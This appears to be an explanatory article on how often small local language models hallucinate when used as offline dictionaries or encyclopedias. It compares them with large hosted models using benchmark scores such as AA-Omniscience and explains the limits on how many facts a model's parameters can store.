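# Hallucination in Small Local Language Models Used as Offline Reference Tools

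## What happens when a small language model is used as an offline reference?

A language model is a program that writes by predicting the next short piece of text, over and over. Most people use one over the internet, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which run on their makers' servers and are usually very large. A small local language model is one that a person can download and run on a laptop or phone. It has up to about 40 billion parameters (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what a model outputs), and often fewer than 10 billion. After the download it needs no internet connection, so some owners use it like a dictionary or encyclopedia. They type in a word or a factual question and accept the answer.

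A small language model used as an offline reference nearly always gives a fluent answer, but that answer is wrong far more often than a large hosted model's would be. The errors are unmarked and stated as confidently as everything else, which *Intro to GenAI*, a teaching page from the University of Central Florida, counts among the biggest problems with them.

### How people came to use models this way

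The best-known description of the practice comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models. In July 2025 the journalist Grace Huckins opened an MIT Technology Review guide to running models on a laptop with Willison's plan to keep a couple of downloadable models on a USB stick for the end of the world. He compared them to a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Willison (2025) quotes the passage and some of the guide's practical advice in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*. Huckins suggests Ollama and LM Studio for laptops, and an app called LLM Farm for the iPhone. She ran Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters, on an old iPhone 12 and reported that it "hallucinates constantly".

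Willison explained on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the USB stick was partly a joke, and that he had been laughing when he told the reporter about it. He agreed with the many people who pointed out that it would be sensible to put a copy of Wikipedia on the stick. But he still thought a mid-sized model on a solar-powered laptop would be useful to have after a collapse.

Others have since built for that market, some only half seriously. Nield's *There's no reason this thing won't still work in a hundred years* (2026) describes CrankGPT, an offline chatbot that runs on a hand-cranked Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) with 8 GB of memory. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* recommends that people in hurricane-prone areas include downloadable models in their emergency bags. Amanda Caswell's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* (Tom's Guide,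 October 2026), written after a spell of storms, presents such a chatbot as helpful when the power goes out and answers become hard to find.

On the same day, Williams (2026), in *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse*, covered Survival LLM, a free app for questions such as how to purify water or treat a burn. Williams writes that the app's model is trained on survival topics, but the app's own page, *Survival LLM*, describes ordinary models from IBM, Alibaba and NVIDIA with a library of medical references, government guidance, survival manuals and about 930,000 Wikipedia articles. The app searches this library for each question and shows which articles it used for the answer.

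In retrieval, software fetches text from a collection of documents and gives it to the model along with the question. Unlike training, this does not change the model's parameters. Willison's USB stick holds models but no library, so it allows only closed-book answering, in which the whole answer has to come from the parameters. Retrieval does not make a small model reliable. In the app makers' own test of 22 blackout and first-aid questions, an 8-billion-parameter model got the main point right on 14, and a 27-billion-parameter model on 21.

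### Parameters, open weights and memory

The number in a model's name usually gives its parameters in billions. Nalpas notes in *Understand LLM sizes* that web developers think of size as download size, but a model's documented size is its parameter count, so "Gemma 2B" means two billion parameters, not two gigabytes. Parameters are also called weights. A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download them, which makes local use possible. The hosted models behind ChatGPT and Claude stay on their companies' machines.

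There are many small models to choose from. As of late 2026, the measurement firm Artificial Analysis ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B highest in general capability among models of 4 to 40 billion parameters, in its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The same list includes Google's Gemma 4 31B and the much smaller K2 Horizon 7B. K2 Horizon 3.7B and MiniCPM5-2B lead the firm's companion list, *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, which covers sizes that suit phones and old laptops.

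Memory decides which of these a given person can run. Most models store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 60 GB, more than most laptops have. The usual remedy is quantization, which means storing the parameters with fewer bits so that the model fits in less memory. The cost is precision: fewer bits make for rougher numbers, as Prakash (2026), in *Local AI Weekly #11*, puts it. Google describes the sizes and bit counts of its Gemma 4 family as a set of trade-offs between capability on one side and processing, memory and power on the other. A reference page titled *Gemma 4* lists what the trade comes to in memory:

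| Gemma 4 version | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 3.2 GB | 4.6 GB | 9.6 GB |
| E4B | 5 GB | 7.5 GB | 15 GB |
| 26B A4B | 15.6 GB | 25 GB | 48 GB |
| 31B | 17.4 GB | 30.4 GB | 58.3 GB |

The "E" in a model's name stands for "effective", and the file holds more parameters than the number in the name. "A4B" means that only about 4 billion of the model's 26 billion parameters are active at each step. This makes the model faster, but all 26 billion still have to be in memory, so it needs nearly as much memory as the 31B version.

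The figures for other families are close to these. LM Studio's *Qwen3.5 4B* lists a minimum of 4 GB of memory for that model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, and its *Qwen3.5 27B* lists 17 GB. Willison, in *23 posts tagged “lm-studio”*, calls 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop, but many people own less powerful machines. Survival LLM's installer installs its 27-billion-parameter model only on Macs with at least 32 GB, and installs the 8-billion-parameter one on a computer with 16 GB.

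### Looking up and generating

A dictionary and a language model can return the same sentence, but they produce it in very different ways. A dictionary stores entries, so a reader who looks up a word either finds it or sees that it is missing. For example, a pocket dictionary may well omit "snath", the long handle of a scythe. The reader then knows to look elsewhere and has not been given a false definition.

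A language model has no entries, and so it has no gaps. It works in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and its vocabulary often runs to more than a hundred thousand of them. Given any stretch of text, the parameters yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Those probabilities always add up to 1. Some token therefore comes out as a likely continuation whether or not the training text ever dealt with the subject. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For a question *q* and an answer made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

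P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *q*) = P(*x*₁ | *q*) × P(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor measures how well one token continues the text before it. None of them measures whether the finished sentence is true.

Suppose someone asks a small model "What is a snath?", and the word was so rare in its training text that the parameters barely connect it with scythes. The probabilities in this example are invented. Answers to questions of this form nearly always begin by repeating the term, so the tokens "A", "sn", "ath", "is" and "a" each get a probability close to 1. (Rare words tend to be split into several tokens, here two.) The next token has to begin the definition. "Type" gets 0.35, "small" 0.15, "tool" 0.08 and "long" 0.03, and thousands of others share the rest. The software picks "type", and "of" is almost certain to come next.

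The next word should be a noun, and this is the step where knowing what a snath is would matter. The model gives "knot" a probability of 0.12, "fish" 0.10, "tool" 0.09 and "handle" 0.02. If the model picks "knot", the following words are easy to predict again, because the training text contained plenty about knots, and "used", "by", "sailors", "to" and "secure" are all likely after "a type of knot". The reader then sees "a snath is a type of knot used by sailors to secure a sail".

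Only one or two steps in that sentence went badly, and the reader cannot see which. "Knot" and "sailors" look equally certain on the screen, although "knot" was one weak candidate among many and "sailors" was almost inevitable. A model that knew more about farm tools would have used the same procedure, but it would have rated "handle" far more likely than the alternatives at the crucial step and given the right definition. A model can also produce the words "I don't know", which are tokens too. It does so when training has made them a likely reply to such a question, not because it has searched for an answer and found none.

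An advantage of a language model over a dictionary is that someone who can picture the handle of a scythe but has forgotten what it is called can describe it instead. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion on frontpage argued that a model would be useful after a disaster less for its stored knowledge than because it can handle vague or badly worded questions and explain an answer again in simpler terms. That is a fair argument for using a model to find the right word or topic, but a weaker one for believing what the model then states about it.

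### A model beside a copy of Wikipedia

The programmer Evan Hahn followed up on Willison's comparison with Wikipedia within days. His *Comparison of Local LLMs and Offline Wikipedia Sizes for Practicality* compared the sizes of models from Ollama's library that can run on some consumer hardware with those of the offline Wikipedia editions that the Kiwix project publishes. The sizes overlapped, and in Willison's summary, English Wikipedia was 13.82 GB, slightly smaller than Mistral Small 3.2 at 15 GB and larger than Qwen 3 14B or Gemma 3n.

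Willison labels the 13.82 GB as the full text without images, and that is probably a mistake. Kiwix produces each Wikipedia in three editions: one with only the introductions and fact boxes, one with full articles but no images, and one with everything. GalacticStone (2025), in *Kiwix updated the English version of Wikipedia .ZIM files*, lists the English files of August 2025 at 43 GB without photos and 111 GB with them. No edition of the full text would have shrunk to a third of that a month earlier, so Hahn's figure most likely belongs to the introductions. With current models, and the larger Wikipedia files, the comparison looks like this:

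| Download | Size | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 3.4 GB | frob, in *qwen3.5-instruct* |
| IBM Granite 4.2 8B | 6 GB | *Survival LLM* |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.6 GB | frob |
| Survival LLM's full library | 9 GB | *Survival LLM* |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18 GB | *Survival LLM* |
| English Wikipedia, full text | 43 GB | GalacticStone |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super | 80 GB | *Survival LLM* |
| English Wikipedia with images | 111 GB | GalacticStone |

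The complete text of English Wikipedia is more than twice the size of a good laptop model and about seven times the size of the model that a 16 GB computer can comfortably run. English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). If a 6 GB model held nothing else, it would have less than 900 bytes for each article, but its parameters also have to encode grammar, arithmetic, computer code and other languages.

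Comparing download sizes leaves out the memory and processing a model needs. A model has to sit in working memory while it runs and keeps the processor busy for every answer. An encyclopedia file can stay on the disk until someone opens a page, and Hahn expected offline Wikipedia to run better on his ancient, low-power laptop. But storage is cheap enough that few people need to choose between the two. The first reply in the Hacker News discussion asked why not have both, and Survival LLM is one example of that approach.

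### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, as in the sailors' knot example. Several other faults also give a reader a wrong or useless answer, but they have different causes and fixes.

A model whose training text ends in 2024 will name Francis as the current pope. That was correct when people wrote the text. A printed almanac from 2024 has the same fault, and a newer model or almanac corrects it. A different problem is an answer that addresses the wrong meaning of a question. Someone who asks what a bit is, meaning the part of a horse's bridle, may get an accurate account of binary digits. Rewording the question will fix this.

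Retrieval introduces its own kind of error, the unfaithful summary. For example, a first-aid manual in the library might say to cool a burn under running water for 20 minutes, and the model, given that page, might write 10. Anyone who opens the page can see the discrepancy. Many writers call this a hallucination too, and UCF uses the word broadly enough to include mistakes in analysing data that the user supplied. But an unfaithful summary is a failure to use a text, whereas a closed-book error comes from the model's parameters alone and leaves the user no page to check.

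A model that abstains, or declines to answer, is not hallucinating. The number of false statements therefore depends on both how many questions the model can answer correctly and how often it answers the ones it can't. A model that can answer very few questions correctly could still be a safe reference, though a limited one, if it reliably declined the questions it would get wrong.

Laptop models also differ from the chatbots most people are used to in more than size. Hosted chatbots often search the web and retrieve pages before they answer. If ChatGPT gets a definition right and an 8-billion-parameter model gets it wrong, the reason may be ChatGPT's larger size, or it may be that ChatGPT retrieved the relevant page. To isolate the effect of size, both models have to answer closed-book.

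## How much more often do small local models err than large hosted ones?

On a test of hard factual questions, taken without documents or search, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B answers about 70% of the questions wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5, a hosted model from 2025, answers about half wrongly, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a leading hosted model of 2026, about a quarter. The small model errs between 1.4 and 3 times as often. The difference in right answers is larger, with 13% for Qwen3.5 4B, 39% for GPT-5 and 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures come from one benchmark, whose questions are far harder than most of what people look up.

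### The AA-Omniscience test

The benchmark is AA-Omniscience, from the measurement firm Artificial Analysis. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. The questions were meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answers. For example, one question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and another is which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop".

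Every question has a single short answer, such as a name, date or number. The model has to answer without consulting any sources. An instruction before each question tells it to answer only if it is confident, and adds that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

A second language model then compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. They chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. They ran each model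 on the questions only once because they had found that scores for a sample of models hardly changed over ten runs.

### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the partially correct ones, *i* the incorrect ones and *a* the questions the model declined. The total is *N* = *c* + *p* + *i* + *a*, and the benchmark's three scores are

accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

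net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

Accuracy measures how much the model knows. The hallucination rate measures how often the model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't answer correctly. The net score, which the first version called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, and declining leaves the score unchanged.

Someone who looks things up has more use for a fourth number, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. It follows from the first two scores:

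wrong-answer share = *i* / *N* = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 4B an accuracy of 12.8% and a hallucination rate of 80%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 128 right. Of the other 872, it answers 80%, or 698, wrongly and declines or is partially correct on the remaining 174. The net score is 100 × (128 − 698) / 1,000, or −57, which matches the published figure.

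GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It answers 390 of the 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 610, it answers 494 (81%) wrongly, and on 116 it declines or is partially correct. Its net score is about −10.

GPT-5's hallucination rate is one percentage point higher than Qwen3.5 4B's, but Qwen3.5 4B gives 204 more wrong answers and 262 fewer right ones. Excluding partially correct answers, a definite answer has about a 15% chance of being right if it comes from Qwen3.5 4B and 44% if it comes from GPT-5. Both models guess at about the same rate when they lack the answer, but GPT-5 lacks it less often.

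A hallucination rate can also make a model look much better than it is. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters. At that rate it gives at most 10 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, but the rate does not measure how many it answers correctly. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Because only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, such a program would have come fourth, a limitation of the net score that they acknowledge.

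### Small and hosted models side by side

The table below gives scores on the first version (v1) of the benchmark. The second-to-last column is the share of right answers among those that were either right or wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Right when it answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B 2507 (small) | 12.7% | 84% | 73% | 15% | −61 |
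| Qwen3.5 4B (small) | 12.8% | 80% | 70% | 15% | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (small) | 14.7% | 82% | 70% | 17% | −56 |
| GPT-5 (high) (hosted) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (hosted) | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% | about −6 |
| Grok 4 (hosted) | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (hosted) | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (hosted) | 67% | about 73% | 24% | 74% | 43 |

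The small models' scores date from March 2026 and Fable 5.1's from September. The other hosted scores come from Jackson and colleagues and from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The wrong-answer shares, the "right when it answers" column and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

For anyone choosing a small model, the most useful comparison is between Qwen3.5 9B and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a hosted model from Anthropic. Haiku's accuracy is barely higher, but it gives fewer than a third as many wrong answers because it declines most of the questions it cannot answer. When Fable 5.1 cannot answer a question, it guesses almost as readily as the small models do. Its share of wrong answers is fairly low only because it answers so many questions correctly.

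How bad a score of −57 is depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer gains the reader one point and a wrong one loses *k* points. A model is better than no model only if *k* is smaller than its accuracy divided by its wrong-answer share. That limit is 0.18 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.79 for GPT-5 (high) and about 2.8 for Fable 5.1. A reader who wants a lead to check later may well set *k* below 0.18, but one who acts on the answer directly will not, at least on questions as hard as these.

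A small model can be more capable overall without recalling more facts. Artificial Analysis also computes an Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. That index rose from 18 for Qwen3 4B 2507 to 27 for Qwen3.5 4B, but accuracy on AA-Omniscience barely changed, from 12.7% to 12.8%. The net score improved by four points, mainly because the newer model guesses slightly less.

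The same split appears among the largest models that fit on a good laptop. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) pairs two of them with versions of GPT-5 that have the same Intelligence Index:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Net score on AA-Omniscience v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | −42 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 42 | −10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | −45 |
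| GPT-5 (low) | 39 | −10 |

The laptop models even score higher on some tests. Qwen3.5 27B beats GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on multi-step tasks that use tools, and Gemma 4 31B beats GPT-5 (low) on hard tasks in a computer terminal. On factual questions they trail by 32 and 35 points. Both laptop models ran in thinking mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, and Artificial Analysis concludes that reasoning effort alone cannot close the gap. A buyer choosing an offline reference therefore can't learn much about a model's factual accuracy from its general ranking.

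Models from different companies differ in much more than size, so comparing models within one family shows the effect of size more clearly. Within Qwen3.5, the net score improves unevenly with size, from −57 at 4 billion parameters to −56 at 9 billion, −42 at 27 billion and −30 at 397 billion, which is too large for an ordinary laptop. The launch article found that accuracy also rose with size across models with open weights, which has to do with how much a given number of parameters can store. It did not find that larger models guess less. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because it declined to answer more often. Models of similar size can also score differently. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, a model for phones, scored −83, which *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* describes as worse than its competitors' scores.

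Hosted models have also improved much faster on this test. The best net score on v1 rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 by September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The small models in the table date from before the summer of 2026. Newer ones such as Qwen3.8 27B may do better, but they would have to gain more than 80 points to catch up.

### The newer version of the test

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced v1 with v1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm cut the set to 3,000 questions, dropped questions that had become too easy for the leading models, removed the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The firm warns that v1.1 scores are not directly comparable with v1 scores.

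No simple correction would make v1 and v1.1 scores comparable, because most models score lower on v1.1 but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The grading model also changed twice within v1, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash in early 2026 and then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August, so small differences between v1 scores from different months mean little. A change of grader could hardly explain gaps of 30 points or more, though.

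Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The page predates GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68%, which puts its wrong-answer share at 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which, with its net score, implies an accuracy of about 59% and a wrong-answer share of about 5%. It answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but gives fewer than a quarter as many wrong answers.

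On v1.1, the best hosted models now err on about one expert question in twenty, and more than nine in ten of the answers they give are right. No hosted model came close to that a year earlier. Training on the published questions does not seem to explain the high scores, since Artificial Analysis found that results for 86 models differed by an average of 0.2 points between the public and private parts of v1.1.

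### Easier questions

Jackson and colleagues caution that their classification of models as reliable or unreliable may not hold for easier or harder questions. The gap between small and large models must shrink on very easy questions, since almost any current model can name the capital of France.

The gap may well be wider on the kinds of questions that AA-Omniscience leaves out. While building v1, the firm tried its questions on models from many leading labs and used the results to keep the set difficult. Such a filter tends to remove questions that all the large models answer correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model would have got some of those wrong because it lacks the larger models' knowledge.

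For more ordinary subjects, the most useful figures come from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, who had 11 models write long answers and checked the individual claims in them. The subjects came from three existing benchmarks. FActScore asks for biographies, LongFact++ for long factual answers, and WildHallucinations for descriptions of people, places and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. The table shows what percentage of a model's claims had support, for seven of the models:

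| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.7% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 44.5% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 53.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.5% | 65.0% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.1% | 75.2% | 37.1% |

Larger models usually do better here too, although Llama 3.1 8B beats a Qwen model four times its size on biographies. The last column is closest to everyday use, because it covers things that people had discussed with chatbots. There, the checker found support for only 42% of the claims made by even the best of the 11 models, Qwen3 14B. The checker may have missed evidence for some true claims, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

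The percentages are still well above the 13% accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter models on AA-Omniscience. Part of the reason must be that a model writing freely can stick to the safer facts about its subject, whereas an expert question requires one particular fact. A request for a definition falls in between, because the reader chooses the word but not which facts the model gives about it.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) compares 11 models in 30 languages. Models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than models with 7 to 9 billion. The average rates, 7% to 12% depending on the model, are shares of tokens, so they can understate how often answers are wrong. A 20-token sentence with the wrong year might have only one or two bad tokens, a rate of 5% to 10%, but it would still be a wrong answer.

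These results show that model size still matters on questions below expert level, at least between one billion and about 30 billion parameters, and that small models' errors go beyond obscure points of law. They don't compare small models with hosted ones on easy questions.

### Do errors snowball faster in bigger models?

Chakrabarti draws what sounds like the opposite conclusion from these experiments, that bigger language models are less reliable. This conclusion is based on how the error rate changes during an answer. An early false claim makes further false claims more likely, as when "knot" led to the sailors in the scythe example. Chakrabarti measured the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative rise from start to end, and found that the relative rise is generally steeper in bigger models.

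On LongFact++, 26.5% of Qwen3 4B's claims are unsupported at the start of a response and about 49% at the end, a relative increase of 87%. Qwen3 32B goes from 11.1% to about 28%, an increase of 153%. The larger model's error rate grows faster in relative terms, but the model is still more accurate at the end than the smaller one. On subjects taken from real conversations, the 4B model goes from 59% to about 82% and the 32B model from 45% to about 85%. The larger model's lead has disappeared by the end, though the margins of error are wide.

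The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in this deterioration between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B on biographies, is due in good part to the smaller model's high starting rate. At the start, 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported. Since no rate can exceed 100%, that rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms, and it rose by 5.8%. The larger model's rate started at 13.8% and more than tripled.

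Odds, the chance of an unsupported claim divided by the chance of a supported one, have no such ceiling. During an answer, the smaller model's odds of error roughly double, and the bigger model's grow about fivefold. The increase is larger in the bigger model, but far less than 39 times larger.

A second measurement in the paper is consistent with the first. In Qwen3 0.6B, 74% of claims that follow a supported claim are unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that follow an unsupported one (1.08 times the rate). In Qwen3 8B, the figures are 29% and about 50% (1.71 times the rate). The increase after an unsupported claim is larger in the 8B model, but its next claim is still more likely to be supported than the 0.6B model's.

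Chakrabarti also had a stronger model steer the choice of tokens at risky steps, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. This is good evidence that the snowballing causes errors and is not just a sign of a difficult subject. The method is less useful as a remedy on a laptop, because anyone who can run the stronger model could ask it the question directly.

All 11 models have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, so the paper compares small local models with one another and not with large hosted ones. It does give owners of small models a reason to ask for short answers, because the first sentence of a reply is more likely to be true than the fourth paragraph.

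### Summarizing a supplied text is a different test

Some writers deny that small models hallucinate more than large ones. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reports a hallucination rate of 2.8% for Intel's Neural Chat 7B and 3% for GPT-4, a hosted model that the article estimates to be about 250 times as large. Intel and Vectara, which runs the ranking and first published the article, have an interest in the result. Both models are several generations old.

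Even if Vectara's figures are accurate, they may be irrelevant to closed-book answers. Vectara's test gives a model a text to summarize and checks for statements the text does not support. A model can do this well without knowing anything about the subject, as long as it reads well and adds nothing.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, ran a similar kind of test in four languages. They gave five models Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage, and had a trained classifier flag any part of a reply that the passage did not support. These are the shares of answers with at least one flagged error:

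| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

In English, size hardly matters for this task. A 12-billion-parameter model does as well as one with 70 billion, which fits Intel's claim, and even the tiny model stays faithful to the passage 93% of the time. In Danish and Icelandic, the tiny model strays from the passage in more than half of its answers. Thoresen and Smart note that their classifier may raise false alarms, particularly in languages with less training text, so the Icelandic error rates may be too high. Even so, a reader of Icelandic cannot assume that a small model will repeat a page correctly, let alone answer correctly without one.

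These results matter for apps with a library, such as Survival LLM, but not for a model alone on a USB stick. Even with a library, a model that rarely writes unfaithful summaries may still give poor answers, as the mixed results of Survival LLM's own test suggest.

Much of the confusion arises because these sources define "hallucination rate" differently. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Intel and Vectara use the term for failures to summarize a given text, while Thoresen and Smart use it for a share of tokens and list the share of answers separately. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore have a rate of 2.8% on one page and a 9-billion-parameter model a rate of 82% on another, and both figures can be correct.

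### Everyday lookups

None of these tests measures how often a small model misleads someone who uses it as a dictionary or encyclopedia. That rate depends on what people look up, and in particular on how much of it is common knowledge. Suppose a model errs on 5% of common questions, an invented figure, and on 70% of rare ones, which is roughly Qwen3.5 4B's result on expert questions. If nine lookups in ten are common, the overall share of wrong answers is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 70%, or 11.5%. If only six in ten are common, the same model's share is 31%.

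The questions people ask a reference tool are likely to be harder than a random sample of words or facts, because people rarely look up what they already know. They more often look up unusual words and details they only half remember.

AA-Omniscience's test conditions also differ from offline use. Its prompt includes an instruction to decline when unsure, and Qwen3.5 4B still gave a right or wrong answer to about 83% of the questions. Someone at a laptop types "What is a snath?" without that instruction, usually into a quantized copy of the model. The benchmark's questions also call for a name, a date or a number, which a grader can check against a reference. A definition can be partly wrong, or true of a related word instead, and a score for short exact answers doesn't measure how often that happens.

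## Why does a smaller model know fewer facts?

A smaller model knows fewer facts because it has fewer parameters to store them in. Experiments put the limit at a few bits of information per parameter, and real models store far less because most facts appear too rarely in the training text for the model to learn them. The first facts missing from a smaller model are long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training data. A small model also has more trouble than a large one recalling the facts it did store.

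### How much fits in a parameter

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, because nine such questions are enough to narrow 500 years down to one. The more possible answers there are, the more bits a model needs to store the right one.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so that a model couldn't work out one detail from another. With 67,200 possible birth dates, the date alone takes 16 bits, and the five details together take about 47. They then trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and calculated the fewest bits each model must have stored to reproduce the details as accurately as it did. This came to about 2 bits per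 parameter in models of many sizes and shapes.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens. These contain no patterns, so a model can only memorize them. The researchers measured memorization by how much the trained model's predictions helped compress the strings. As they gave a model more strings, the amount it memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they took as its capacity. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

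In a third experiment, from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that memorized random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in all three experiments, though the number of bits stored per parameter differed.

For a model with 4 billion parameters, 2 bits each makes 8 billion bits, or 1 GB. That would be room for the details of about 170 million of the invented people. The other two measurements give somewhat different capacities:

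| Material memorized | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.4 GB |
| Invented biographies | 2 | 1 GB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 1.8 GB |

These are extrapolations. The models in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities have at most 7 million parameters, so the last row depends on the pattern holding over a nearly 600-fold increase in size.

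### Why real models store much less

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words and believe, without having measured it, that the words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or at most 0.7 bits per word. Wikipedia accounts for 4.5 billion of the words, so at that rate its facts would fit in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a phone.

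No model that runs on a phone knows close to all of Wikipedia. The estimate describes what a model could store if its developer trained it only on the facts and repeated each one often enough. Real training data includes other text and doesn't repeat every fact often enough.

To reach 2 bits per parameter, the models had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and models built like Meta's Llama stored somewhat less. The wording could vary between exposures, so a single pass through a large dataset can supply all 1,000. Wikipedia alone may well mention a thousand times that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, but an obscure fact might appear only on one page and a few copies of it.

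Other text also competes for the parameters, so models keep frequent facts but lose most rare ones. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the useful knowledge that models stored fell by a factor of 20 if they saw each fact 100 times, a factor of 3 at 300 times, and a factor of 1.3 at 1,000.

If those ratios held for a model with 4 billion parameters, its 1 GB of capacity would shrink to 0.5 GB for facts that appeared 100 times in training, and to 25 MB if the training data also contained junk. Heavy quantization can lower the capacity further. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that labeling every useful text with a marker, like the name of its source website, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. Only a developer can do this, because the labels must be in the training data.

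Real training sets also contain far more text than a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 500 tokens for every bit of capacity at their rate. In their experiments with ordinary text, models that ran out of capacity memorized less of each individual text and relied more on general patterns. General patterns help a model write fluently, but they don't supply specific facts, such as what a snath is.

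### Size and frequency together

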